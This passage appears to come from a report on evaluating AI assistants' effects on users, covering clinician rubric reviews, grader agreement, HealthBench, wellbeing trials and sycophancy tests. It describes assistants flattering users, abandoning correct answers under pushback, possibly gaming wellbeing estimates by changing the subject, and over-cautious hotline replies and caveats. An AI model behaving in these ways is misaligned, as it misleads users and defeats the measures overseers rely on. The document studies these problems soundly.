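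If the company still judges conversations without checkable results by thumbs ratings and return visits, the assistant remains under pressure to flatter users where they are least able to notice a bad answer. Conversations about relationships, the riskiest kind in Anthropic's study of disempowerment, have almost no checkable results. A company that reports a success rate should also report what share of conversations the rate covers and how it judges the rest.

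## Expert review of conversations

In an expert review, qualified people such as doctors or therapists grade conversations against a rubric, a written list of criteria. They can judge whether advice about a divorce or a worrying rash was sound, even though such a conversation leaves no record comparable to a merged pull request and the user may never learn that the advice was bad. Because reviewers judge the reply instead of what happened afterwards, a company can get results before launch.

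### Running a review

The company first picks a domain where bad answers do harm and users can't easily spot them, such as medicine, law or mental health, and recruits people who handle such cases for a living. They write the rubric and give each criterion points. For a user who describes chest pain, it might read:

- Tells the user to call emergency services now: +10
- Asks whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw: +4
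- Suggests that the cause is probably indigestion: −8

The score is the points a reply earns divided by the most it could earn. A reply that recommends an ambulance but attributes the symptoms to indigestion gets 2 out of 14, or 14%.

Writing the rubric takes expert time, but having a language model write it can make the evaluation less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a test, *RubricBench*, in which automated judges were about 27% more accurate with expert criteria than with model-written ones. The model-written criteria tended to focus on surface features such as format and length.

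A random sample of conversations shows how the assistant performs in ordinary use but catches few rare cases. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, 1,000 random users will include one or two of them. A targeted sample, chosen by software that flags likely cases, finds many more but can't show how common they are.

Graders shouldn't know which version of the assistant wrote a reply, and each should grade an equal number of replies from each version. If one clinician objects to 35 replies in 100 and a more lenient colleague objects to 25, giving each a different version would create a ten-point gap even if the versions were identical. Two or more experts should also grade some of the same replies independently, so that the company can measure how much they agree.

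Finally, the company gives a language model the rubric and some graded examples, then tests the model on graded replies it hasn't seen. If the model agrees with the experts about as often as they agree with each other, it can grade thousands of replies from every candidate version. As with a model that judges task success, the company has to repeat the check for each new version.

### What 80% agreement means

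Suppose two clinicians grade the same 100 replies:

| | Second clinician: undesired | Second clinician: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First clinician: undesired | 20 | 10 |
| First clinician: acceptable | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 replies. But each called 30% of the replies undesired, so if they had handed out grades at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

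kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

The clinicians got about halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

This disagreement makes small differences between models hard to detect. If each reply is either acceptable or not, and clinicians make independent mistakes equally often in both directions, 80% agreement implies that each clinician is wrong about 11% of the time. A true gap of five points between two versions then shrinks to a measured gap of 3.9. By the rule used for delayed ratings, detecting it takes about 2,240 replies per version, instead of the 1,344 needed if clinicians made no mistakes. At ten minutes a reply and $150 an hour, comparing two versions costs about $112,000 instead of $67,000. A company that grades only 100 replies per version can reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more.

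Having three clinicians vote on each reply cuts the error rate to about 3.5%. The company then needs only about 1,425 replies per version, but with three grades each, that makes 4,275 grades. When replies are plentiful, it's cheaper to grade more of them with one clinician each. Extra graders make more sense for rare cases, where the company may have only a few hundred conversations.

### Why physicians disagree

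*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. 186 physicians marked whether replies met particular criteria, usually with two physicians per case. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they marked 77% of criteria as met, the formula above gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

Differences in strictness between physicians explained little of the variation in their marks. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of it, and removing the seven most unusual graders' votes lowered disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 82% came from chance and from how particular physicians reacted to particular replies.

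Borgohain and Mariathas found that wording and length together explained only about 1% of the disagreement between graders, though graders disagreed more over criteria that call for a value judgment. Vague wording is often suspected as a cause, and *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of a criterion that leaves too much to the grader.

Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. A company can reduce disagreement somewhat by giving graders fuller cases, though missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation. Dropping incomplete cases altogether would be a mistake, because that is when a good assistant asks a question.

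No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent, but it could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who saw the same borderline breast biopsy twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### OpenAI's clinicians

In August 2025, OpenAI said it had worked with over 90 physicians in more than 30 countries to build rubrics for long, complex conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, gave the first detailed results. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of replies or advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 replies from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models.

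| | Mental health emergencies | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, graded by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies graded | 677 | 630 | 507 |
| Replies that met policy, graded by a model (August GPT-5, then October) | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
| Estimated share of weekly users affected | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

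The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI did not publish the share of replies the clinicians called undesired, which is needed to calculate kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. If that share was 50%, kappa was between 0.42 and 0.54. If it was 30%, kappa was between 0.31 and 0.45.

Improvements this large are probably real despite the disagreement, but their size is uncertain. The three counts in the table add up to 1,814, so they seem to cover all the models together. If the 677 mental health replies were split evenly between two models, and half of GPT-4o's were undesired, the true fall could be between about 26% and 50%. OpenAI also doesn't say in its post whether graders knew which model had written a reply, or whether the people who wrote ideal replies also did the grading.

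The model's grades improved much more than the clinicians' did. In the model's grades on mental health, the share of replies that broke policy fell from 73% for the August version of GPT-5 to 8%, a cut of 89%. The clinicians found a cut of 39%, although they compared against GPT-4o, an older model that outside psychiatrists considered worse. One likely reason is that OpenAI built the model-graded tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, as described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Suppose two equally good models each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. In a test made up of the first model's failures, the first fails every time and the second fails about 10% of the time. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent normal traffic.

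### Estimating how many people are affected

Of 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. OpenAI cautions that for events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimate substantially.

Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and detection software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. Per million users, it would flag 630 real cases and 999 false alarms, so the estimated rate would be 0.16% instead of 0.07%. Clinicians can correct for the false alarms by grading a few hundred flagged conversations. The 70 missed cases are much harder to count because they are spread among about 998,000 unflagged users, and a reviewer would have to read the conversations of about 14,000 of them to expect to find one.

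OpenAI didn't publish the error rates of its own software. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That estimate covers people who are vulnerable, while OpenAI's covers people who show signs in a given week, so both could be right.

### HealthBench and its automated grader

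OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes 5,000 realistic conversations, some of them synthetic, and 48,562 criteria (about ten per conversation) written by 262 physicians. The language model GPT-4.1 does the grading. *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that in OpenAI's validation, GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician's agreement with colleagues in five of seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third.

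That is reassuring about typical grades, but physicians' individual mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of replies, while a flaw in the rubric or the grader biases every score in the same direction. For example, a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains. OpenAI now deducts 2.99 points (out of 100) for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds points for shorter replies at the same rate.

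Adjusting for length can affect the score more than the change in the model does. Between GPT-5.5 Instant and the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the unadjusted score rose from 50.9 to 52.1, while the average reply shrank from 1,922 to 1,514 characters. The adjusted score rose from 51.4 to 55.0, and two-thirds of that 3.6-point headline gain comes from the adjustment. Rewarding shorter replies seems sensible, since patients have to read them, and OpenAI publishes both scores.

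At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric in *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI's version of HealthBench for clinical work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the company's claim that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access. Comparisons with doctors need more caution because the format may favor the AI. As The Decoder pointed out about the original HealthBench, doctors don't normally write chat-style answers.

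### What later releases report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test on ordinary traffic instead of hand-picked hard cases. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labeled the results automatically. It predicted that the rate of unacceptable mental health replies would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Because those users had been replying to an older model, the test can't show how the new one might steer a conversation over several hours.

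For long conversations, OpenAI uses simulated users that try to draw out bad replies, and it grades every message the assistant writes. On self-harm, 90.1% of messages from the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol met policy, down from 96.7% for the previous model, so the share that broke policy tripled. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that it had seen no rise in undesirable replies in live experiments and would investigate the discrepancy.

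How reassuring that is depends on the size of the experiments, which OpenAI didn't give. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% in the share of bad replies to those messages would take around 800 of them per version, or about 1.6 million total messages per version and 3.2 million in all. ChatGPT has enough traffic for that, but a small pre-launch test might not include that many messages.

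These scores also measure something narrower than the clinicians did. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, complained that OpenAI's mental health measures check only for policy violations, when what matters is whether the reply helps or harms the user. The objection seems fair, since a reply that recites a hotline number and changes the subject could pass, though a psychiatrist might well call it undesired. A company that relies on policy scores should still have clinicians grade a fresh sample at each major release.

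OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds tests in which the model has to recognize danger from the whole conversation because no single message reveals it. User preferences would be a poor guide to progress here. OpenAI tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognize risks that emerge over time, and found no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies written with and without them.

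### What outside reviewers could see

Common Sense Media, a research and advocacy group focused on young people and technology, reviewed AI chatbots with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab. Klein (2025) reports in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* that the testing took four months. The psychiatrists used their clinical experience to write scenarios covering 13 conditions, and the team posed as teenagers in conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, using teen accounts where the companies offered them.

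Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found that the chatbots often responded well to a single explicit statement. They did much worse when symptoms emerged gradually, and moved on to side issues or offered medical explanations for psychiatric symptoms. The group rated the risk to teenagers "unacceptable". Weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations.

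The two findings are compatible because OpenAI's figure came from difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, while the psychiatrists also tested eating disorders, mania, anxiety and other conditions that a teenager may never name. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 gave better, more specific advice than GPT-4o but could not pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges.

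| | OpenAI | Common Sense Media and Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Real users' conversations | Yes | No |
| Share of users affected | Estimated | Unknown |
| Versions before release | Yes | No |
| Other companies' assistants | Not in these results | Yes |
| Safeguards outside the model | Off in most pre-release tests | On |
| Who chose the cases | OpenAI | The reviewers |

Outside reviews also go out of date quickly. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model during those four months. The reviewers couldn't measure whether any teenager was better or worse off. Still, outsiders can find failures that a company's tests don't target. Researchers who tested ChatGPT Health found that it under-triaged more than half of the cases that physicians judged to be emergencies. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health) adds that crisis alerts sometimes appeared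 in lower-risk scenarios but not in some higher-risk ones.

A company could combine the two approaches by letting outside clinicians choose the scenarios and run them on an unreleased version. This would cost little more than an internal review, and the company couldn't tune the model to the cases in advance.

### Clinicians' standards and users' wishes

Even a well-run review measures what professionals think a good reply looks like, which may differ from what users think. Some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the same month as the clinicians' favorable grades, Turley told OpenAI's staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users.

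Common Sense Media argues that in mental health conversations with teenagers, the goal should be a quick handoff to human care. That standard seems right for a 15-year-old who describes hearing voices. It's harder to defend for an adult who had a bad day at work and wants to talk about it, or who has already seen a therapist and has a specific question.

One option is to divide the rubric between experts and users. Experts should decide the criteria on accuracy and danger, because users are badly placed to judge them and may prefer a confident wrong answer. Users have a much better claim to decide the criteria on tone, length and how often the assistant suggests professional help, and the company can ask them through delayed ratings.

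The company also needs to grade replies to harmless messages that look alarming. OpenAI does this for Astra by measuring how often it refuses legitimate requests or adds excessive caveats. Otherwise, an assistant that answers every sad message with a hotline number would score well on a rubric written only to catch dangerous replies.

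## Wellbeing surveys and controlled trials

To find out whether an assistant leaves people lonelier a month later, a company has to survey them about their lives and compare people who had different versions of the assistant, or none. A clinician can judge whether a reply was safe, but can't tell how lonely the person who received it is a month later. Delayed ratings don't measure this either, because they cover only particular conversations.

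### What the surveys ask

Psychologists have already written and tested questionnaires for most of what a company would want to know. Each asks several questions about one subject and combines the answers into a score. Researchers who study chatbots often use these:

| Subject | Typical measure |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | Eight questions from the UCLA loneliness scale |
| Contact with friends and family | Six questions from the Lubben social network scale |
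| General wellbeing | WHO-5, a five-question scale |
| Mood | How positive and how energetic a person feels right now |
| Need satisfaction | Whether people feel competent and free to make their own choices |
| Dependence | Emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use of it |
| Satisfaction with other people | Ratings of recent social interactions |

Different aspects of wellbeing can move in different directions, so a single score may hide a problem. *Long-term Measurements* separates scales of pleasure and satisfaction from scales of growth, meaning and purpose, and a pleasant chatbot could easily raise pleasure and satisfaction without changing the others. Dependence also needs its own questions, since someone can be in a good mood and still feel unable to manage without the assistant.

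### Why heavy users look worse off

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have used both surveys and a controlled trial to study the wellbeing of ChatGPT users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) began with an 11-question pop-up survey in November 2024. They showed it to a random sample of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's mode for spoken conversations, and to "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

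The survey received 4,076 responses. Power users and the other group answered similarly, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. The survey has the same weakness as thumbs ratings, because people chose whether to answer. It also appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

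Even a survey that everyone answered couldn't show what heavy use does to people. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 users are lonely and that the assistant has no effect on loneliness. Half of the lonely users become heavy users because they want company, and a tenth of the others also use it heavily. The heavy users are then 150 lonely people and 70 others, so 68% of them are lonely, compared with 19% of light users. A company could mistake this difference for evidence that the assistant does serious harm.

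Following the same people over time doesn't by itself show what caused a change in them. Phang and colleagues used a language model to label signs of emotional use in power users' conversations, then fitted a trend line for each person. Most trends were flat or falling, but a small group's emotional use rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives had caused the rise. For example, someone whose marriage ends may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

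### The month-long ChatGPT trial

A controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions at random. The OpenAI and MIT team recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text only, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three topic types (personal, practical or no set topic), which made nine groups. Only 981 people finished, or about 109 per group. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages, according to the full account of the trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025).

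By the end of the trial, participants were on average less lonely but also socialized less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT because every group used it, and Phang and colleagues say they would add a comparison group that didn't. Loneliness can fall for other reasons, as it did in a later trial among students who had settled into their semester.

The finding that drew the most concern was that people who spent longer with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and socializing less. But the researchers randomized the voice and the topic, while participants chose how long to talk, so the extra time may not have caused these outcomes. Time spent had a correlation of −0.22 with change in socializing, which means it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. People who socialized less at the start also used ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09), as in the invented example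 above.

People who started with the lowest socialization scores tended to improve. Phang and colleagues suspect regression to the mean, in which people with extreme scores on one survey tend to score closer to average on the next. A company that surveyed only its loneliest users before and after a launch would probably see an improvement even if the launch had no effect.

Voice users did better than text users on loneliness, dependence and problematic use once the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment weakens the randomization. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the tenth of users who spent the most time, so the voice may have led people to talk longer. If so, a comparison of voice and text users who spent equal time compares different kinds of people. A company should first report the unadjusted difference between its randomized groups,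 and treat any adjustment for use during the trial as exploratory.

### Warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which meant acting like a friend by expressing emotion, telling stories about itself and showing interest in the user. They used five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with 0 as the unaltered model.

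On a 100-point scale, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that tested the versions in a single session would have overestimated the lasting advantage almost threefold. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any stage.

Mood followed a similar course. Averaged over the month, people felt 2.5 points more positive after talking to a relationship-seeking version than after talking to a colder one. The benefit declined by 0.12 points per session with the warm versions and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 with the cold ones. At those rates, the advantage would have shrunk from a little over 3 points to a little under 2.

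None of this appeared in the wellbeing scales. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

Attachment did increase. People who had the warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a 5.8-point stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Both effects peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 sits at about 0.28, so ordinary assistants may already be fairly close to the level that produces the most attachment.

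They also looked for people who wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. This figure is less reliable than the others because they measured "wanting" through weekly reports of sadness over four weeks, and the average rise came mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access.

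People assigned to discuss personal and emotional subjects ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people assigned to discuss British politics. A comparison with a separate group that talked to the AI only once suggests that the political conversations improved emotional health and the emotional ones had no effect. This explanation is tentative because the researchers didn't assign people to that group at random.

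### Flattery and personal advice

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. All three versions ran on GPT-4o with different instructions.

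After each session, people with the sycophantic version were more likely to say that it understood them, that the conversation had helped and that they intended to act on its advice. The other surveys gave a less favorable picture. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group:

- rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations);
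- came closer to preferring the AI over friends and family as a source of personal advice (0.19 standard deviations);
- spent about as much time with other people, and reported no difference in mood.

The trial is relevant to product metrics because of its social satisfaction result. A company that looked only at session ratings would choose the sycophantic version, but it would at least hesitate if it also asked users about their social satisfaction.

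The harm was small, though, and the trial was designed to find it. The researchers picked topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery does the most damage there. Of the four primary outcomes, only the preference for AI over people differed, and social satisfaction was a preregistered exploratory measure. The trial may also have understated the harm, because it lasted only three weeks and the AI remembered nothing between sessions, whereas commercial assistants often have memory.

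In a separate experiment, 500 people talked briefly with each of the three versions, unlabeled and in random order, and picked the one they would most want to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Preference tests and competition for users would therefore both favor the sycophantic version.

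Taking advice isn't evidence of benefit. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) studied people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes about subjects such as health, careers and relationships. Participants reported following the advice, according to the summary in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). The study is titled *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. A company that measured whether users took the advice, which is the first question in a delayed-rating survey, would have recorded a success.

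### Personalization

Akbulut and her colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether personalization changes how people relate to an assistant. For five days, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot that had no information about them, a memory of earlier sessions, or a profile based on a questionnaire they had filled in. The personalized versions did not make people feel closer to the chatbot, accept more of its impossible suggestions or regret more of what they had told it.

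All three groups felt closer to the chatbot over the week and found it more useful. The group without personalization and the group with memory also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. As in the OpenAI trial, every group used AI, so answering the same questions repeatedly might explain some of these changes.

In the surveys, people with the memory version didn't report being more open than the others, but the conversation logs showed that the number of personal details in their messages rose faster from day to day. This result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests, so it needs repeating. It suggests that a company should check what people say about their behavior against its own records.

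### Giving up AI for two weeks

Trials that compare versions of an assistant can't show whether people would be better off without any of them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the design of the Facebook deactivation studies to AI. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI assistants for 14 days in one group and one day in the other.

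Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.028). If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The group also reported more in-person interaction (0.18) and more social support (0.10). Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Emotional state and general psychological wellbeing did not change significantly at either point.

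Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. About 84% named productivity as their most frequent purpose. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues argue that an assistant can replace small social exchanges just by being a convenient source of help. In the written answers, though, 42% of the group reported little or no change in their social lives.

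The loneliness result calls for caution. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be tiny. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. Also, 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group didn't finish, though the researchers got similar estimates after reweighting the data to allow for this.

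The comparison with Facebook is mildly reassuring for AI companies, since people who left Facebook reported better wellbeing overall. But the trial gives some reason to doubt that only companion chatbots affect social life. Its main limitation for product teams is that it measures the effect of AI assistants as a whole, so it gives little guidance on which feature to change.

### Apps built for wellbeing

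The results look better for software designed to improve wellbeing, but the company that sells it is often involved in the research. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot checks in on users' moods and suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting a friend. Two of the researchers work for the app's maker and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. The researchers who recruited students and collected data at the study's three colleges reported no conflicts of interest.

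In a six-week trial in the fall of 2024, 486 students were randomly assigned to an app or a waiting list. By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings than those on the waiting list. They also improved more on loneliness, belonging and resilience. The groups did not differ significantly in depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings.

Students on the waiting list got nothing, so the benefit may come partly from receiving attention or from knowing what the app was for. The statistical evidence is also weak. For most of the scales that improved, the p-values for the difference in trend are between 0.01 and 0.04. The results table has 11 scales and subscales, so a strict correction for multiple tests would require p-values below about 0.005. That correction is too strict because the scales overlap, and the consistent direction of the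 results is some evidence of a benefit.

The outcomes may have differed because Flourish directs people toward activities with others, while Kirk's warm chatbot mostly offered conversation with itself. A company could test this idea by randomizing whether its assistant ends personal conversations by suggesting that the user call a friend.

### How small an effect a trial can find

By the rule used above for learning tests, two groups of n people can reliably reveal a difference of about 4/√n standard deviations. Applied to the trials above, it gives:

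| Trial | Who ran it | People in each main group | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab | 327 | 0.22 |
| Kirk and colleagues | University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute | About 810 | 0.14 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Oxford and Stanford universities | 341 | 0.22 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Google DeepMind | 331 | 0.22 |
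| Zhao and colleagues | Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon universities | 313 | 0.23 |
| Cachia and colleagues | Flourish staff and college researchers | 243 | 0.26 |

These figures assume that researchers compare only final scores. Most of them did better by also using each person's score from before the trial, which removes much of the difference between people. The number needed in each group is then

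16 × (1 − r²) / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting and r is the correlation between a person's scores before and after. If r is 0.7, a company needs about 816 people per group to detect 0.10 standard deviations, instead of 1,600. Detecting 0.05 takes about 3,260.

Two weeks without AI changed loneliness by about 0.10, and outright flattery changed social satisfaction by 0.20. As with learning tests, successive releases will usually differ too little to justify a trial of each. Trials make more sense for the few design choices likely to matter, such as memory, voice, warmth and messages that prompt people to return.

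### Running trials as a routine

Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about, and agree to, any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. That rules out hiding one inside an ordinary A/B test. The practical alternative is a standing panel. The company invites a random sample of users, explains that their version of the assistant may vary, asks permission to link their survey answers to their usage, and pays them. People who agree will differ from people who don't, so the company should compare the two groups' past use and weight the panel to correct for any differences.

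Everyone answers the survey before the company assigns versions at random. Further surveys after two, four and twelve weeks would distinguish a first impression from a lasting effect. The trial should end with a post-period like Google's, with everyone on the same version and one more survey a few weeks later. That last survey could detect delayed effects. In the deactivation trial, people who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their choices at the later follow-up, but not when the two weeks ended.

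The loneliness, social contact and WHO-5 scales have 19 questions in total, and a few more would cover dependence and satisfaction with other people. Zhao and colleagues paid $22.25 for a full set of surveys. At that rate, paying the 1,632 people needed to detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations would cost about $36,000, before recruitment, dropouts and staff time.

Like retention and delayed ratings, an average wellbeing score can miss serious harm to a few people. Suppose a feature makes one user in 100 lonelier by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The average changes by 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that takes 160,000 people per group before allowing for dropouts. If all the harmed users are among the heaviest tenth of users, a trial of that tenth alone would show a change of 0.10 and need only 1,600 people per group, or half that if the analysis adjusts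 for baseline scores. The company has to select heavy users based on their use before the trial, since the feature may change how much people use the product.

### When the result is null

A result that isn't statistically significant can mean that a feature is harmless or that the trial was too small, and the confidence interval usually shows which. Before the trial starts, the company should decide how large a decline would stop a launch. Suppose it picks 0.10 standard deviations. With 100 people per group and no baseline adjustment, a measured difference of zero has a 95% interval of about ±0.28, so a decline nearly three times the limit is still plausible. With 2,000 per group the interval is about ±0.06, and the company can reasonably conclude that the feature doesn't cause an average decline as large as 0.10.

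If the interval still includes the unacceptable decline, the company should extend the trial or repeat it before a full launch. Using the same scales each time lets it pool the results, so four trials of the same feature with 400 people per group are together about as precise as one with 1,600 per group. It should also name one or two main outcomes in advance. A company that checks 20 scales at the usual 5% threshold will get one false positive on average if the feature has no effect, and it may be tempted to report only the scale that happened to improve.

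A clear result for dependence still matters when the result for wellbeing is null. Kirk's trial found no change in emotional health, with a fairly narrow interval, and an increase in attachment. This suggests that a month of warm conversation made people want more of it and did them no measurable good. A company with that result could still launch the feature, but it couldn't honestly market it as good for users, and it would have reason to follow the most attached users for longer than a month.

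### Google's proposal for long-term evaluation

Panels are slow, and researchers at Google and Google DeepMind want faster measures to use alongside them. *Long-term Measurements* proposes measuring how people change as they use an assistant, collecting conversations that follow the same people over long periods, and developing training methods that take those changes into account. It reports no experiments of its own.

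The paper compares three ways of collecting the data. Controlled trials can show cause, but people may behave differently when they know researchers are reading. Logs of ordinary use are natural and plentiful, but they can't show cause, and companies own most of them. Simulated users can safely be exposed to a harmful chatbot, but they drift into unrealistic behavior over long periods and can't reveal a risk that is missing from their training data. The paper concludes that researchers need to combine the methods.

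They also point out that existing tests ignore calendar time. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be exploring the subject, while ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations may indicate a growing problem, although the amount of text is similar. A company could look for this in its logs by tracking each user's conversations by date and flagging a sharp change in the trend.

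The fastest measure they discuss uses a language model to read what a person writes and estimate their score on a scale. It would cover everyone, including people who never answer surveys. The researchers warn that such estimates are weak unless validated, and that a person who never mentions loneliness may still be lonely. The company could validate the estimates on the panel, whose members both answer the questionnaire and use the assistant. If the estimates track members' answers, and still do when the assistant changes, they could help the company choose which features deserve a full trial.

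The paper suggests using such estimates in training, which is safer if they serve as a limit than as a reward. A limit could block a version whose users seem to be getting worse. Using the estimates as a reward runs into the problem Meta had with hearts. A model that scored well whenever people's messages sounded less lonely could learn to change the subject when someone brought up loneliness, which would improve the estimates without changing the questionnaire answers.

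## Testing for sycophancy and dependence before release

A wellbeing trial takes weeks, so a company can't run one on every candidate version. It can test a version for sycophancy in a day or two with a set of prompts, the model's replies and a way to grade them. These tests measure only what the assistant writes, so trials are still needed to measure its effect on people over weeks. Five kinds of test cover most of what companies and outside researchers look for.

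| Behavior | What the model is given | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | A factual question, then an objection to its answer | A right answer becomes a wrong one |
| Echoing opinions | A user's background and views, then a disputed question | It sides with the user more often than chance |
| Excessive validation | A personal problem, often one where the user was at fault | It reassures, avoids direct advice or accepts a doubtful premise |
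| Drift | A long conversation with a simulated user who keeps pushing | A later reply breaks a rule that earlier ones kept |
| Encouraging reliance | A simulated user who is lonely or attached | It presents itself as a substitute for other people, or urges the user to stay |

### Giving up a correct answer

This is the easiest behavior to grade, because the questions have right answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used a published test called SycEval, which works in four steps:

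1. The model answers 500 math problems and 500 medical questions.
2. A second model marks each answer right or wrong, and the researchers discard unusable ones.
3. A third model writes four objections of increasing force, from a plain "I think it's..." to one that cites a source.
4. The tested model responds, and the second model marks the new answer.

Suppose a model answers 500 questions and gets 400 right. Under pushback, 60 of the 400 flip to wrong, and 30 of the 100 wrong answers flip to right. Then

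regressive rate = 60 / 400 = 15%

progressive rate = 30 / 100 = 30%

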